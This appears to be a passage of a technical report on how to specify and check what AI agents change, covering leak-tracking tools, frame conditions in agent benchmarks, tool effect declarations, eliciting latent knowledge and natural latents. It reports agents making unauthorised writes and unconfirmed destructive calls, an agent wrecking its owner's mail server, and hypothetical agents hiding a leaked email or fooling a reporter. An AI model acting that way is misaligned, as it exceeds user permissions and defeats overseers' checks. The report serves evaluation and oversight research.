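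Labels can also miss real leaks if they don't follow the data everywhere. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested FIDES on 400 scenarios, in half of which untrusted data affected a sensitive action. FIDES flagged 106 of the 200 scenarios without such influence and missed 92 of the 200 with it. In one missed case, an agent stored a confidential forecast in its memory and copied it into a report three days later, after the label had been lost. These figures may understate how well FIDES works, since 40 of the misses came from four agent frameworks in which it flagged nothing.

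NeuroTaint, the tool Cai and colleagues built, had 16 false alarms and 13 misses on the same scenarios. It checks whether the source and the output have similar meanings. If they don't, it prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would have acted the same way without the source, which is an estimate of what a second run would show.

Xu and colleagues reduce false alarms by examining the model's attention, the mechanism through which it draws on earlier text. They prove that, for small changes to an input, a standard language model's output can depend on that input only through attention. But the strength of attention is an unreliable measure of influence, because a model can attend strongly to text without using it, and weak attention doesn't rule out an effect. Their tool, Sightline, therefore learns from annotated examples which labels to remove. When they set it to miss about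 1 per cent of real influences, it removed 44 to 66 per cent of the unnecessary labels. A reviewer who can't accept that miss rate has to keep all the labels and tolerate the false alarms.

In the office, a reviewer could declassify any message that follows a fixed template with only the date filled in. This would let P's message through, but also Q's. But with only two possible dates, each message can reveal at most one bit about the ticket, such as whether the fault is still open. Deciding whether the company could accept a leak of that size is easier than judging free text that might contain anything in the ticket.

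## Stating what must not change

Recording a variable doesn't protect it unless φ also constrains it. The simplest specification for the cancelled meeting requires only that the planning meeting on 12 March is gone. Runs A and B both pass, even though the agent emails the two guests in run B. A new example, run E, would also pass, although in it the agent cancels the planning meeting and also deletes the following week's budget review.

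Published tests of agents use several kinds of frame condition to catch such changes. These conditions differ in how much of the state they protect and how they describe what the agent may change.

### Protecting selected parts of the state

*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a real desktop with files, a calendar, email, reminders and notes. A task succeeds if the agent reaches an acceptable final state "while preserving relevant existing state". Each of the 40 tasks has its own checking program, which a language model writes and people review. What counts as relevant therefore depends on that program, and run E passes if the program doesn't check the budget review.

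Liang and colleagues' desktop snapshots also leave things out. The last column gives examples of changes that would not alter them.

| Application | What the snapshot records | Change it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Hashes of the paths and contents in the task's folder | The agent edits a file in another folder |
| Calendar | Events in the next 30 days | The agent deletes a meeting six weeks away |
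| Reminders | Names | The agent moves a deadline |
| Notes | Titles | The agent erases the text of a note |

Even an incomplete record of the real state is more reliable than the agent's own account. When Liang and colleagues let two models describe their changes in text instead of making them, the models' average scores rose from about 60 out of 100 to 67 and 65. The scores rose because a description can't fail the way a real write to a calendar can, not because the models had become better at the tasks.

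An earlier benchmark, *AppWorld* (Trivedi, Khot and colleagues, 2024), explicitly checked for damage. It simulated nine everyday apps and the digital lives of about 100 fictitious people. Its tests examine the final state, accept different ways of completing a task, and check for unexpected changes, called "collateral damage". GPT-4o, the best model tested, solved about 49 per cent of the normal tasks and 30 per cent of the harder ones. In the office, such a test could accept the 12 March meeting as either deleted or marked "cancelled", and still reject run E.

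### Requiring one exact outcome

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, simulate customer service for a shop and an airline. One language model is the agent and another plays the customer. Each run earns a reward of

r = r_action × r_output,

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first factor is 1 only if the final database is identical to the one expected database. The second is 1 only if the agent's replies contain all the information the customer needed. In one task, a customer returns a water bottle and asks how much money two options would save. The agent may make only one change to the database, which is to return the bottle to the right payment card. Its replies must contain "54.04" and "41.64".

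An unwanted change to any of the 1,000 orders in the shop's database fails a τ-bench run. If the agent returned the bottle and also cancelled a stranger's order, the final database would differ from the expected one and the reward would be 0. The definition of the reward therefore contradicts *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), which states that τ-bench checks only the target state and not whether the agent changed something unrelated.

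This protection covers only the database. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn full reward after returning an item without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy requires. This is partly why Cao and colleagues, in the study discussed earlier, found violations in so many runs τ-bench had counted as successes.

An exact match also requires every task to have only one correct outcome. If a customer's instructions don't say which payment card to use, two correct runs can leave the database in different states. Yao and colleagues therefore revised each instruction until they could find no ambiguity, and ran every shop task more than 40 times to find the ones that agents almost always failed. Even so, four of the 40 failures in a sample of 115 runs came from errors or ambiguities in the instructions.

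An office reviewer would find this hard to copy. If the user wants the guests to receive a short explanation, many wordings would be acceptable, but the expected state could contain only one.

### A closed-world rule over a database

Pysklo and colleagues keep the broad protection but allow more than one correct outcome. They built copies of four services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project management, and Google Calendar. Each copy is a database with one table for each kind of object, such as events, and one row for each object. The testing program copies all the tables immediately before and after a run, then sorts the differences into three groups:

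- A row is *added* if it exists only afterwards.
- A row is *deleted* if it existed only before.
- A row is *modified* if it exists at both times but at least one field has a different value.

The program matches rows by their primary key, an identifier that stays with a row when its other fields change.

The author of a task describes the expected changes in *assertions*. Each assertion gives the kind of change, the table, conditions on the fields and the number of rows. An assertion for the cancelled meeting might read:

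```
diff_type:       deleted
entity:          events
where:           title = "Planning", date = 12 March
expected_count:  1
```

The conditions need care. Without the date, an agent that deleted the 19 March meeting instead would satisfy the assertion.

The author also writes an *ignore list* of fields that may change freely, such as the time at which the database last updated a row. Let Δ be the set of all differences, A the set of assertions and F the ignore list. The run is clean if

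Δ \ cover(A, F) = ∅,

where cover(A, F) is the set of differences that match an assertion or involve only ignored fields. This is a closed-world rule, because a single unexplained difference makes the run unclean and sets the score for the whole task to zero. If an agent satisfies eight of ten assertions but deletes one row that it shouldn't have, it scores 0 out of 10.

In run A, Δ contains one deleted event, which the assertion explains. In run E, Δ contains two, and nothing explains the deletion of the budget review, so the run scores zero. Run B also scores zero if the database has a table for sent messages. The author didn't need to foresee the budget review or the email because, as with a modifies clause, the author lists only what may change.

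The benchmark has 224 tasks, split fairly evenly among the four services. Language models drafted the tasks and people reviewed them. Without documentation for the services, nine models scored between 38.0 (Llama 4 Scout) and 88.1 (DeepSeek V3.2) out of 100. These scores don't measure how often agents cause side effects, because an agent also loses points for work it leaves unfinished.

Each run takes place in a fresh copy of the service where nobody else is active, so the agent must have caused every difference. In a live office, other people are active too. Suppose a database has 2,000 fields, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing during a run for reasons unrelated to the agent. If these changes are independent, the chance that none occurs is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14 per cent. A closed-world rule without exceptions would then reject about 86 per cent of correct runs. A reviewer can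 avoid this by testing in a private copy, by recording who made each change, or by writing a long ignore list, which weakens the protection.

### Comparing writes with permissions

The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, called SABench, takes its changes from the agent's own tool calls, so a colleague's edits don't appear. From the record of each run, a program extracts every write that succeeded. It notes the tool, the action, the object, the fields, and whether the write reached anyone outside the organisation. If W is the set of these writes, the damage is

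W \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit).

A_explicit contains the writes the user authorised, and A_implicit contains the minor bookkeeping that goes with them. A write stays in W even if the agent later reverses it, so the rule also covers some harms that comparing two snapshots would miss.

The next table applies the frame conditions to the office, assuming the checking program can read the calendar, the outbox and the agent's tool calls.

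| Frame condition | Run A | Run B | Run E | Run A, while a colleague adds an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The final state equals one expected state | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| An assertion or the ignore list explains every difference | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| The user authorised every write by the agent | pass | fail | fail | pass |

One SABench task is very close to run B. A user asks the agent to reply to a client's complaint, and the ticket system contains an open ticket about the same fault. Four of the eleven models replied to the client and then added a comment to the ticket. They satisfied the goal, but the comment counts as damage because nobody asked for it.

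### How often agents exceed their permissions

In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 11 models each attempted 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks once, for a total of 2,211 runs. Of these, 337 (15.2 per cent) contained at least one unauthorised write. Among the runs that satisfied the user's goal, 252 (12.8 per cent) contained one. A check on the goal alone would have passed all 252.

The 12.8 per cent figure mostly reflects tasks with deliberately ambiguous requests, which account for 192 of the 252 runs. In one such task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two emails fit the description. The agent should ask which one the user means, so the authorised set is empty and any write counts as damage. These tasks have no goal conditions, so every run satisfies the goal automatically. On the 156 tasks with clear requests, 60 of the 1,477 runs that satisfied the goal contained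 an unauthorised write. This rate of 4.1 per cent (95 per cent interval 2.2 to 6.4) is the better estimate of how often an agent does what the user clearly asked and also does something unauthorised.

Unauthorised writes were about twice as common in tasks with linked records, such as a recurring meeting, an email thread, or an email and a ticket about the same incident. The published rates can be broken down further:

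| | Tasks with linked records | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous requests | 156 of 231 runs (68%) | 36 of 264 runs (14%) |
| Clear requests | 59 of 770 runs (8%) | 86 of 946 runs (9%) |
| All requests | 215 of 1,001 runs (21%) | 122 of 1,210 runs (10%) |

Linked records made agents more likely to exceed their permissions only when the request was ambiguous. For a reviewer, the risky case is a request that could refer to several linked records, such as "Cancel the planning meeting" when the meeting takes place every week and the user gives no date.

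Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised writes in 5.5 per cent of its runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9 per cent. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both satisfied about 88 per cent of the goals, so task success barely distinguishes them, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised writes in 23.9 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 per cent.

All these figures rely on the benchmark correctly identifying what each user authorised. To test this, three people from outside the project judged 106 writes without seeing the benchmark's results. For 78 writes, a majority gave a definite answer, which matched the benchmark's in 72 cases (92 per cent). The six mismatches were all false alarms, in which the benchmark counted a write as damage but the majority thought the user had authorised it. There was no clear majority for the other 28 writes, so a company would have to set its own rule for such cases.

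The researchers also tried to reduce the damage by changing the agent's instructions. In one version, they told the agent to stop and ask before writing to anyone outside or to an object the user hadn't named. In another, they told it to list all its intended writes before making them. They tested three models on 115 tasks, all with ambiguous requests or linked records.

| | Usual instructions | Ask first | List writes first |
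|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4: runs with unauthorised writes | 18.3% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.4: goals satisfied | 95.7% | 79.1% | 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.5: runs with unauthorised writes | 25.2% | 12.2% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K2.5: goals satisfied | 93.9% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus: runs with unauthorised writes | 24.3% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus: goals satisfied | 97.4% | 84.3% | 95.7% |

Instructing the agent to ask first reduced unauthorised writes by 52 to 71 per cent but lowered the share of satisfied goals by 13 to 17 percentage points. Some of that loss probably came from sensible questions that went unanswered because the test does not simulate user replies. Instructing it to list writes first lowered the share of satisfied goals by less, but the benefit was statistically significant only for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Neither instruction could block a write, so some damage remained in every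 case.

### Whether a notice counts as a change

Agent-Diff and SABench both look strict, but they treat notices to guests differently. Suppose a user asks the agent to move a review meeting to 11:00, and the guests include outside partners. In SABench (*Task Success Is Not Enough*), sending the partners new invitations counts as damage unless the user asked for them. In Agent-Diff, Pysklo and colleagues class notifications with caching and analytics as internal side effects that are irrelevant to the evaluation, and their copies of the services don't have to produce them. An agent that triggers notices to forty people can therefore leave the same tables in Agent-Diff as one that triggers none.

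This makes sense for what Pysklo and colleagues wanted to build, because a copy has to answer the agent's requests just as the real service would, and the agent never sees the notices. But the guests do. The closed-world rule covers a message that the agent posts in Slack because the message has its own row in a table, but an automatic notice has no row, so no assertion can refer to it.

A record of tool calls can also miss automatic notices. If the calendar program emails everyone invited when an agent deletes an event, the record contains only the deletion. Someone who knows how the program behaves has to mark that call as one that reaches outsiders.

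The calendar rules that Doshi and colleagues derived from a hazard analysis add a third position, since they require the agent to email all attendees after every update. The same notice can thus be compulsory, forbidden or invisible, depending on the test. To express any of these positions, the state model needs a variable for notices, such as the set N of pairs (guest, event) for which a notice has gone out. The user can then choose among conditions such as:

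- N stays the same, because the user will phone the guests.
- N gains every invitee of the 12 March meeting and nobody else.
- N gains the invitees from the user's own company only.

Run A satisfies only the first of these, if the calendar program sends nothing automatically.

### Counting only what outsiders can see

The choice of variables can also halve a published damage rate. *Task Success Is Not Enough* recalculates its main result from the same 2,211 runs under more lenient definitions.

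| What counts as damage | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| Any write that the user did not authorise | 15.2% |
| The same, except marking emails as read, and comments or status changes on a ticket the user authorised the agent to change | 15.2% |
| The same, except any extra write to an object the user authorised the agent to change | 13.3% |
| Only unauthorised writes that people outside the organisation can see | 7.6% |

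Excusing bookkeeping makes little difference, since it removes only 12 of the 421 unauthorised writes. Whether outsiders can see the damage matters much more. Only 2.0 per cent of runs with clear requests contained externally visible damage, compared with 27.3 per cent of runs with ambiguous requests. The ranking of models also changes a little. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 have almost the same overall rate, at 18.9 and 18.4 per cent, but their rates of externally visible damage are 12.4 and 8.5 per cent.

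The right row of the table depends on the company. If the main loss is a leak to a client, the last row is the most relevant. But it would pass an agent that wrongly closed every ticket, so it would be a poor measure for a company that depends on its ticket system for repairs. A reviewer can avoid choosing in advance by storing "visible outside the company" as a separate yes-or-no variable for each write. The losses that the author listed at the start then determine which writes φ rejects, and readers can check whether two published rates count the same things.

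### Tools that declare what they may change

Writing permissions for every task takes a lot of work. Some of it can move to the tools, if each tool comes with a statement of what it may change. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office called EffectWorld in which every tool declares one of four effects:

| Declared effect | Meaning | Example |
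|---|---|---|
| Pure | Calculates a result from its inputs alone | Find the date of "next Friday" |
| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | List emails |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move an event |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete an event, send an email |

They classify sending an email as destructive, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because the recipients may already have read it. So the categories depend on consequences for people rather than on changes to the database.

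Each tool also declares a *footprint*, which lists the objects it reads and writes. For example, the tool that updates an event may read and write only the event whose identifier the agent gives it. Tools also declare whether they are *idempotent*, meaning that calling one twice with the same inputs leaves the same state as calling it once. Moving an event to 11:00 is idempotent, but sending an email is not.

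A checking program replays each run and uses these declarations to test three rules. The user must have confirmed every destructive call, the agent must not repeat a write that isn't idempotent, and it must read an object before changing it. A run also fails if anything outside the goal changed. Run B breaks the first rule because the user didn't confirm the email. Run A breaks it too, unless the agent proposed the cancellation and the user agreed. SABench would have passed run A without a confirmation because the user's request already authorised the deletion.

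Kovalenko and Redchych used this office to train small language models. Before training, a four-billion-parameter model succeeded on 53 per cent of the ordinary office tasks. It changed unrelated objects in 10 per cent of them and made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 tasks. After training, it succeeded on 99 per cent, and one version broke none of the three rules.

The caution did not carry over to new tools. In a simulated online shop that the model had never seen in training, its success rate rose from 74 to 83 per cent, but unconfirmed destructive calls, such as payments, rose from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks. The model normally saw only the tools' names, descriptions and parameters. When Kovalenko and Redchych trained another version with the declared effects written into the descriptions, it still made 19 such calls, and the difference from 24 could be due to chance. Larger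 models might do better, since Kovalenko and Redchych tested none above four billion parameters.

These results suggest using declarations in the checking program, whether or not the agent pays attention to them. Let C be the set of variables that changed during a run, D the combined write footprints of all the calls the agent made, and P the set of variables it had permission to change. The reviewer can then look at two differences:

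- C \ P contains changes that the agent had no permission to make.
- C \ D contains changes that no tool declared. Either a declaration is incomplete or somebody else made the change.

Suppose the delete tool declares only that it writes to the event, but the calendar program also emails the invitees. If the state model records notices, they appear in C \ D, and the reviewer learns that the declaration is wrong. Otherwise, both sets look normal. A program can also compare footprints with P before a call runs, so it could block a tool that cancels a whole series when the user asked to cancel one meeting.

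Declarations outside a laboratory are less precise. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only, destructive or idempotent. According to Kovalenko and Redchych, the standard describes these marks as hints that programs should not rely on for security. They also cite a census of 98,291 tools, which found that many had such marks but that the marks were too coarse to show what a call would do. For example, a tool marked "destructive" might delete one meeting or fifty.

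A confirmation can also be misleading. The simulated user in EffectWorld agrees to every proposal it recognises, even one to act on the wrong object, and the checking program then counts the action as confirmed. A specification should therefore record what the user agreed to, such as "delete the 12 March meeting", and compare it with what the agent did.

### Writing and reviewing an ignore list

An ignored field stays in the state model, but φ no longer constrains it. Each entry in the ignore list is therefore a small exception to the closed-world rule, and an entry that covers a whole table is a large one. In Pysklo and colleagues' benchmark, the language model that drafts a task also proposes the fields to ignore, such as timestamps and automatically generated identifiers. People then review each list.

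*Task Success Is Not Enough* offers a good pattern for such entries. The only implicit permission it lists lets the agent mark an email as read if it also does something else with that email, such as replying to it or archiving it. The paper explicitly allows no exceptions for the calendar or the ticket system. An agent that marked fifty unrelated emails as read would still fail, and should, since the user might then overlook them.

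A reviewer can build a list in the same spirit:

1. Take two snapshots with no agent running, separated by the length of a typical run. Any differences are background activity.
2. Do the task correctly by hand and take snapshots before and after. Look for differences that no assertion explains.
3. Find out what causes each difference. If it is part of the task, write an assertion for it. Ignore a field only if no value it could take would matter to anyone.
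4. Limit the entry to the fewest fields and rows that will work, and write down the reason for it.
5. Ask what an agent could do that would change only the ignored field. If the answer includes any of the listed losses, make the entry narrower.

For the cancelled meeting, this might lead to the following entries.

| Background change | Entry that is too broad | Narrower entry | What the broad entry would let through |
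|---|---|---|---|
| The database updates a "last modified" time | Ignore this field everywhere | Ignore it only in rows that an assertion allows to change | Changes that the agent makes and then reverses |
| A guest accepts or declines an invitation | Ignore the attendee list | Allow a new reply if it came from the guest's own account | The agent removes guests or answers for them |
| An email goes from unread to read | Ignore the mailbox | Allow it for emails that the agent needed for the task | The agent deletes emails |
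| The calendar program sends a cancellation notice | Ignore the outbox | Allow one standard notice to each invitee of the 12 March meeting, if the user wants notices | Run B |

The first row is easy to get wrong because timestamps look harmless. If the agent makes the calendar public for ten minutes and then private again, both snapshots show the same sharing setting, but the "last modified" time in the calendar's database row is different. That timestamp works as a history variable that the database already keeps. It is the only sign in the two snapshots that anything happened, so a reviewer who ignores the field everywhere loses this evidence.

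An ignore list also needs review once it is in use. People usually add entries after a false alarm, to let a correct run pass, so the entries are often broader than necessary. Because the snapshots still contain the ignored values, a reviewer can remove one entry at a time and repeat the check on stored runs. If no verdict changes, the list may not need that entry. If some runs now fail, the reviewer should read the differences that caused the failures. For the entry about cancellation notices, the reviewer would open the messages and confirm that each one is the standard notice and went to somebody on the 12 March invitation.

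## Matching the specifier's variables to what the agent represents

Suppose the user asks the agent to cancel the planning meeting, tell colleagues about it and send nothing to outside guests. As in the earlier example of an ontology mismatch, the reviewer's specification identifies outside guests by their email addresses, while the agent identifies them by their employer. An employee who was invited at a private address is therefore an outside guest under the specification, but the agent treats them as a colleague. If the agent emails this employee, it breaks the specification while following the instruction as it understands it. The agent makes the opposite error when it sends no notice to a contractor with a company address, whom the specification counts as a colleague.

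A checking program that reads the recipients from the mail log can detect both errors without knowing how the agent sorts people. The ontology mismatch affects how often the agent fails, but not the program's verdict.

The actual state of the world can differ from the state described by the specifier's variables, and both can differ from the agent's own view of the state, which includes its notes, the text it has read and whatever its neural network represents internally.

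| What disagrees | Example | Effect on an outside checker | Effect on an agent that must follow the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world and the specifier's variables | The mail log omits a message | It can give the wrong verdict | It can comply and still do harm |
| The world and the agent's picture | The agent's notes list a meeting that a colleague has already moved | None | It can break the specification by mistake |
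| The specifier's variables and the agent's categories | The employee with a private address | None | It follows a different rule |

The two "none" entries hold only if the checker reads every value directly from the environment. If it takes the list of recipients from the agent's final summary, or asks the same language model to sort the guests, it inherits the agent's mistakes.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that destroyed its own mail server when it had to choose between obeying its owner and keeping another person's secret. It had not realised that its owner would lose access to the mail too. An outside checker with a variable for "the owner can open the mailbox" would have caught this. Instructing the agent to preserve the owner's access might not have prevented it, because the agent did not connect that access with the server.

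### Carrying a goal from one model to another

An agent may also replace its model of the world after the specification is written. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to the states of its old model, and asks what the goal means in the new one. In one example, the agent must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms.

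De Blanc proposes finding a function g that translates each state of the new model into a state of the old one. If U gives the value of each old state, U(g(x)) gives the value of a new state x. When no single old state fits, g returns a probability for each old state, and the agent averages their values, weighted by those probabilities.

To choose g, de Blanc also defines a function h in the other direction and looks for the pair that makes the two models simulate each other best. Let T₀ᵃ and T₁ᵃ be tables of what happens after action a in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be tables of what the agent's sensors show in each state. The method looks for functions that satisfy these approximations as closely as possible:

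- T₁ᵃ ≈ h T₀ᵃ g, for every action a
- T₀ᵃ ≈ g T₁ᵃ h, for every action a
- A₁ ≈ A₀ g and A₀ ≈ A₁ h

The first line means that translating a state from the new model into the old one, taking the action there and translating the result back should give about the same prediction as using the new model directly. The last line requires the two models to predict the same sensor readings. A program adjusts g and h to reduce the total error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another.

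De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes its corridor has four cells and then learns that it has five. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. This report adds the second goal in the table, using de Blanc's published translation.

| Cell in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
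| Corresponding old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal is the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal is old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over perfectly, partly because the right end has its own sensor reading. The other goal is ambiguous because old cell 3 was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and these are different cells in the longer corridor. The method ranks the cell next to the right end higher, but the specifier may have meant the other one, and we can't tell which from the structure of the two models.

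An office specification can become ambiguous in the same way when a calendar program gains a feature. Suppose φ requires the planning meeting to be "gone", and an update lets users archive a meeting, which hides it as deletion would but keeps the room booked. An agent can work with a value of 0.5 for "gone", but a check has to pass or fail the run, so the reviewer must decide whether "gone" means that the meeting is hidden or that the room is free.

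De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It handles only models with a finite number of states, it is too slow for large models, and the published translation was the best of ten attempts from random starting points.

Defining the goal in terms of sensor readings would avoid the problem, because the readings stay the same whichever model the agent adopts. De Blanc rejects this approach because people care about the environment itself, and an agent may learn to manipulate the readings that represent it.

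### Translating or imitating

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, start from that danger. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose a plan whose forecast looks good. Some plans put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, so Christiano and colleagues ask how to train an additional output, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. ARC, which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

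*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls the desired reporter a *direct translator*. Suppose a person thinks of the diamond's location as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "abroad", while the predictor has one variable for each point in space that describes what is there. The translator finds the points the diamond occupies and reports which of the person's three categories they fall into. It works like an abstraction function whose input is the agent's picture of the world.

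Training might instead produce a *human simulator*. This reporter predicts what a person who watched the predicted video would believe, and gives that as its answer. If the people who label the training examples are always right, the two reporters give the same answers, so training doesn't favor the translator. If the labelers sometimes make mistakes, the simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

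The same thing could happen in the office. Suppose a company trains a reporter on the agent's internal activity to answer "Has anyone outside received the price list?", and employees label the examples by looking at the sent folder. In run D, the agent emailed the list to a guest and deleted the message, so the employees label the run "no". Training then rewards the reporter for giving the answer employees would reach from the sent folder, even though the company wanted a reporter because the sent folder can be misleading.

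Better labels help, because a tester who owns the guest's mailbox can label run D correctly. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar strategy, in which the person who operates the vault tries to fool other observers and then labels the result. They object that a reporter could learn to notice every trick a person could think of and still miss one that relies on physics no person understands. An office agent can get past such a reporter without unknown physics, by using a route that no tester tried, such as the description field of a shared calendar.

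Training could also favour simple reporters, which would help if translating a few concepts takes less machinery than simulating a person. The length of the translation depends on the predictor's model. If the predictor models the world as atoms, the rule for "a person is in the room" may be very long, while the simulator stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues also consider predictors that use higher-level concepts than people do, such as social trends with no reference to individuals. They worry most about messy mismatches, where the AI's internal variables don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise.

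One of their proposals, which works well as a test, is to compare two nearly identical situations, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering. In the office, the agent could send the guest the price list in both runs and delete the sent message in only one. A translator answers "yes" both times, while a simulator answers "yes" only when the message is still in the folder. To pass, a simulator would also have to work out what it would need to say about the other run.

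A tester has to change the fact in question and check whether the answer changes with it, because answers can vary for other reasons. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the predictor's internal state. A reporter could get this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities that fit the video. Its answers would then vary a great deal without tracking the diamond.

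### When a counterpart is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, are more hopeful about shared concepts. They point out that children learn words from a handful of examples and that researchers find many human-interpretable concepts inside neural networks. This suggests that different minds often arrive at similar categories. It doesn't guarantee that any particular variable has a counterpart in the agent, but their theorem gives conditions under which one exists.

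A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations. Suppose the specifier and the agent both have probabilistic models of two observations, X₁ and X₂. The specifier explains them with a latent S and the agent with a latent B. The theorem uses three conditions:

- *Agreement on observables.* Both models assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation.* Once S is known, X₁ says nothing more about X₂ in the specifier's model. The same holds for B in the agent's model.
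- *Redundancy.* X₁ alone is enough to determine S, and so is X₂ alone.

Given agreement and mediation, S is guaranteed to be a function of whichever B the agent uses if and only if S also satisfies redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies mediation and redundancy a *natural latent*.

The proof uses the fact that if X₁ and X₂ each determine S, then S is information they share. By mediation, B captures everything they share, so B must determine S. Conversely, the agent could use X₁ itself as its latent, because once X₁ is known, it provides no further information about X₂. It could equally use X₂. A guarantee that covers both choices requires X₁ and X₂ each to determine S, which is redundancy.

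To see what goes wrong without each condition, let X₁ be an entry in the company's mail log and X₂ the contents of the guest's mailbox. Suppose the log records whether the message arrived and whether the server had to retry, while the mailbox shows only whether the message arrived.

| Missing condition | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Redundancy | The specifier's latent includes retries, which the mailbox doesn't show. The agent can explain how the log and mailbox agree by using "arrived" alone, so it has no counterpart for retries. |
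| Mediation in the agent's model | The agent has learned that the log and mailbox match but has no latent for what they match about. |
| Agreement on observables | The agent treats the log and mailbox as unrelated, so it needs no latent to connect them. |

"Arrived" satisfies all three conditions if the agent makes the right predictions and uses a latent variable to explain them. Specification authors therefore have a practical reason to prefer facts that leave traces in two places.

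The pre-state and post-state can also serve as X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell describe a system in which one component stays the same over a long period while everything else is thoroughly scrambled. The initial and final states both reveal the conserved component and are otherwise independent, so the component is approximately a natural latent. A frame condition protects this kind of component. The pre-state doesn't determine whether the agent will send a new message, however, so for an effect like that the specifier needs two observations made after the event, such as the log and the mailbox.

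The theorem tolerates small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always gives the same majority, which leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first majority. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

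However, natural latents don't always exist. When one does, the theorem implies that a translation exists but doesn't identify which part of the agent's network contains it. Finding that part is the problem Christiano and colleagues describe.

### Wax and infrared

Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples of a natural latent, because separate parts of a gas in equilibrium all reveal the same temperature. An agent can use temperature only if its sensors respond to heat. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested what happens when sensors don't respond to heat.

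In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C, which it could do by lifting the pan. The researchers recorded 180 lifts with a colour camera and an infrared camera on the robot's wrist, and labelled the wax as overheated when its infrared image was bright enough. They trained two *world models*, programs that compress observations into a code and predict how that code will change after each action. One model received only colour images, and the other received both colour and infrared images. For each model, they trained a safety filter that could override the robot's default of leaving the pan where it was.

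The filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with colour images alone, but lifted it in time in all 20 with infrared added. Wax looks different when it melts, so the colour images contained some evidence of melting, but not enough for the filter to lift the pan reliably.

Kim and colleagues used the ratio I(Y; X)/H(Y) to measure how much information the images contain about the safety label, where X is the encoded image and Y is the label, "safe" or "unsafe". Young also proposed this ratio as a score for specifications.

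| | Colour | Infrared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible information about the label | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |
| Accuracy | 0.870 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.626 | 0.983 | 0.988 |

An accuracy of 87 per cent can be misleading when most cases are safe. If one moment in ten is unsafe, a classifier that labels every moment safe is 90 per cent accurate but provides no information. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe cases, so this classifier would score 0.5. Balanced accuracy with the colour images was only slightly higher.

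The information figures are estimated lower bounds. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each code and measured how much it reduced the uncertainty about the label, so a better classifier might have extracted more information. They also had only 40 recordings of the wax for this test and kept a tenth of them for the final evaluation.

A before-and-after checker with the same colour camera as the robot would have the same limitation. Kim and colleagues call this an *estimation gap*, meaning that the observations don't show whether the system is currently violating the constraint.

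The remedy was to use infrared only during training. A third world model received colour images and was trained to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared images. In the next table, a brightness of 0.75 marks overheated wax.

| World model behind the filter | Trials in which the robot lifted the pan | Average infrared brightness when the filter stepped in |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 3 of 20 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
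| Colour and infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Colour only, trained to reconstruct infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The third filter always lifted the pan, although its code contained no more information about the label than before (0.15). It had apparently learned that lifting the pan lowers the risk, without being able to detect how hot the wax was. As a result, it intervened earlier on average than the filter with infrared, and at much less consistent temperatures. The first filter often intervened well before the wax overheated but then left the pan on the hotplate, because its world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to a violation.

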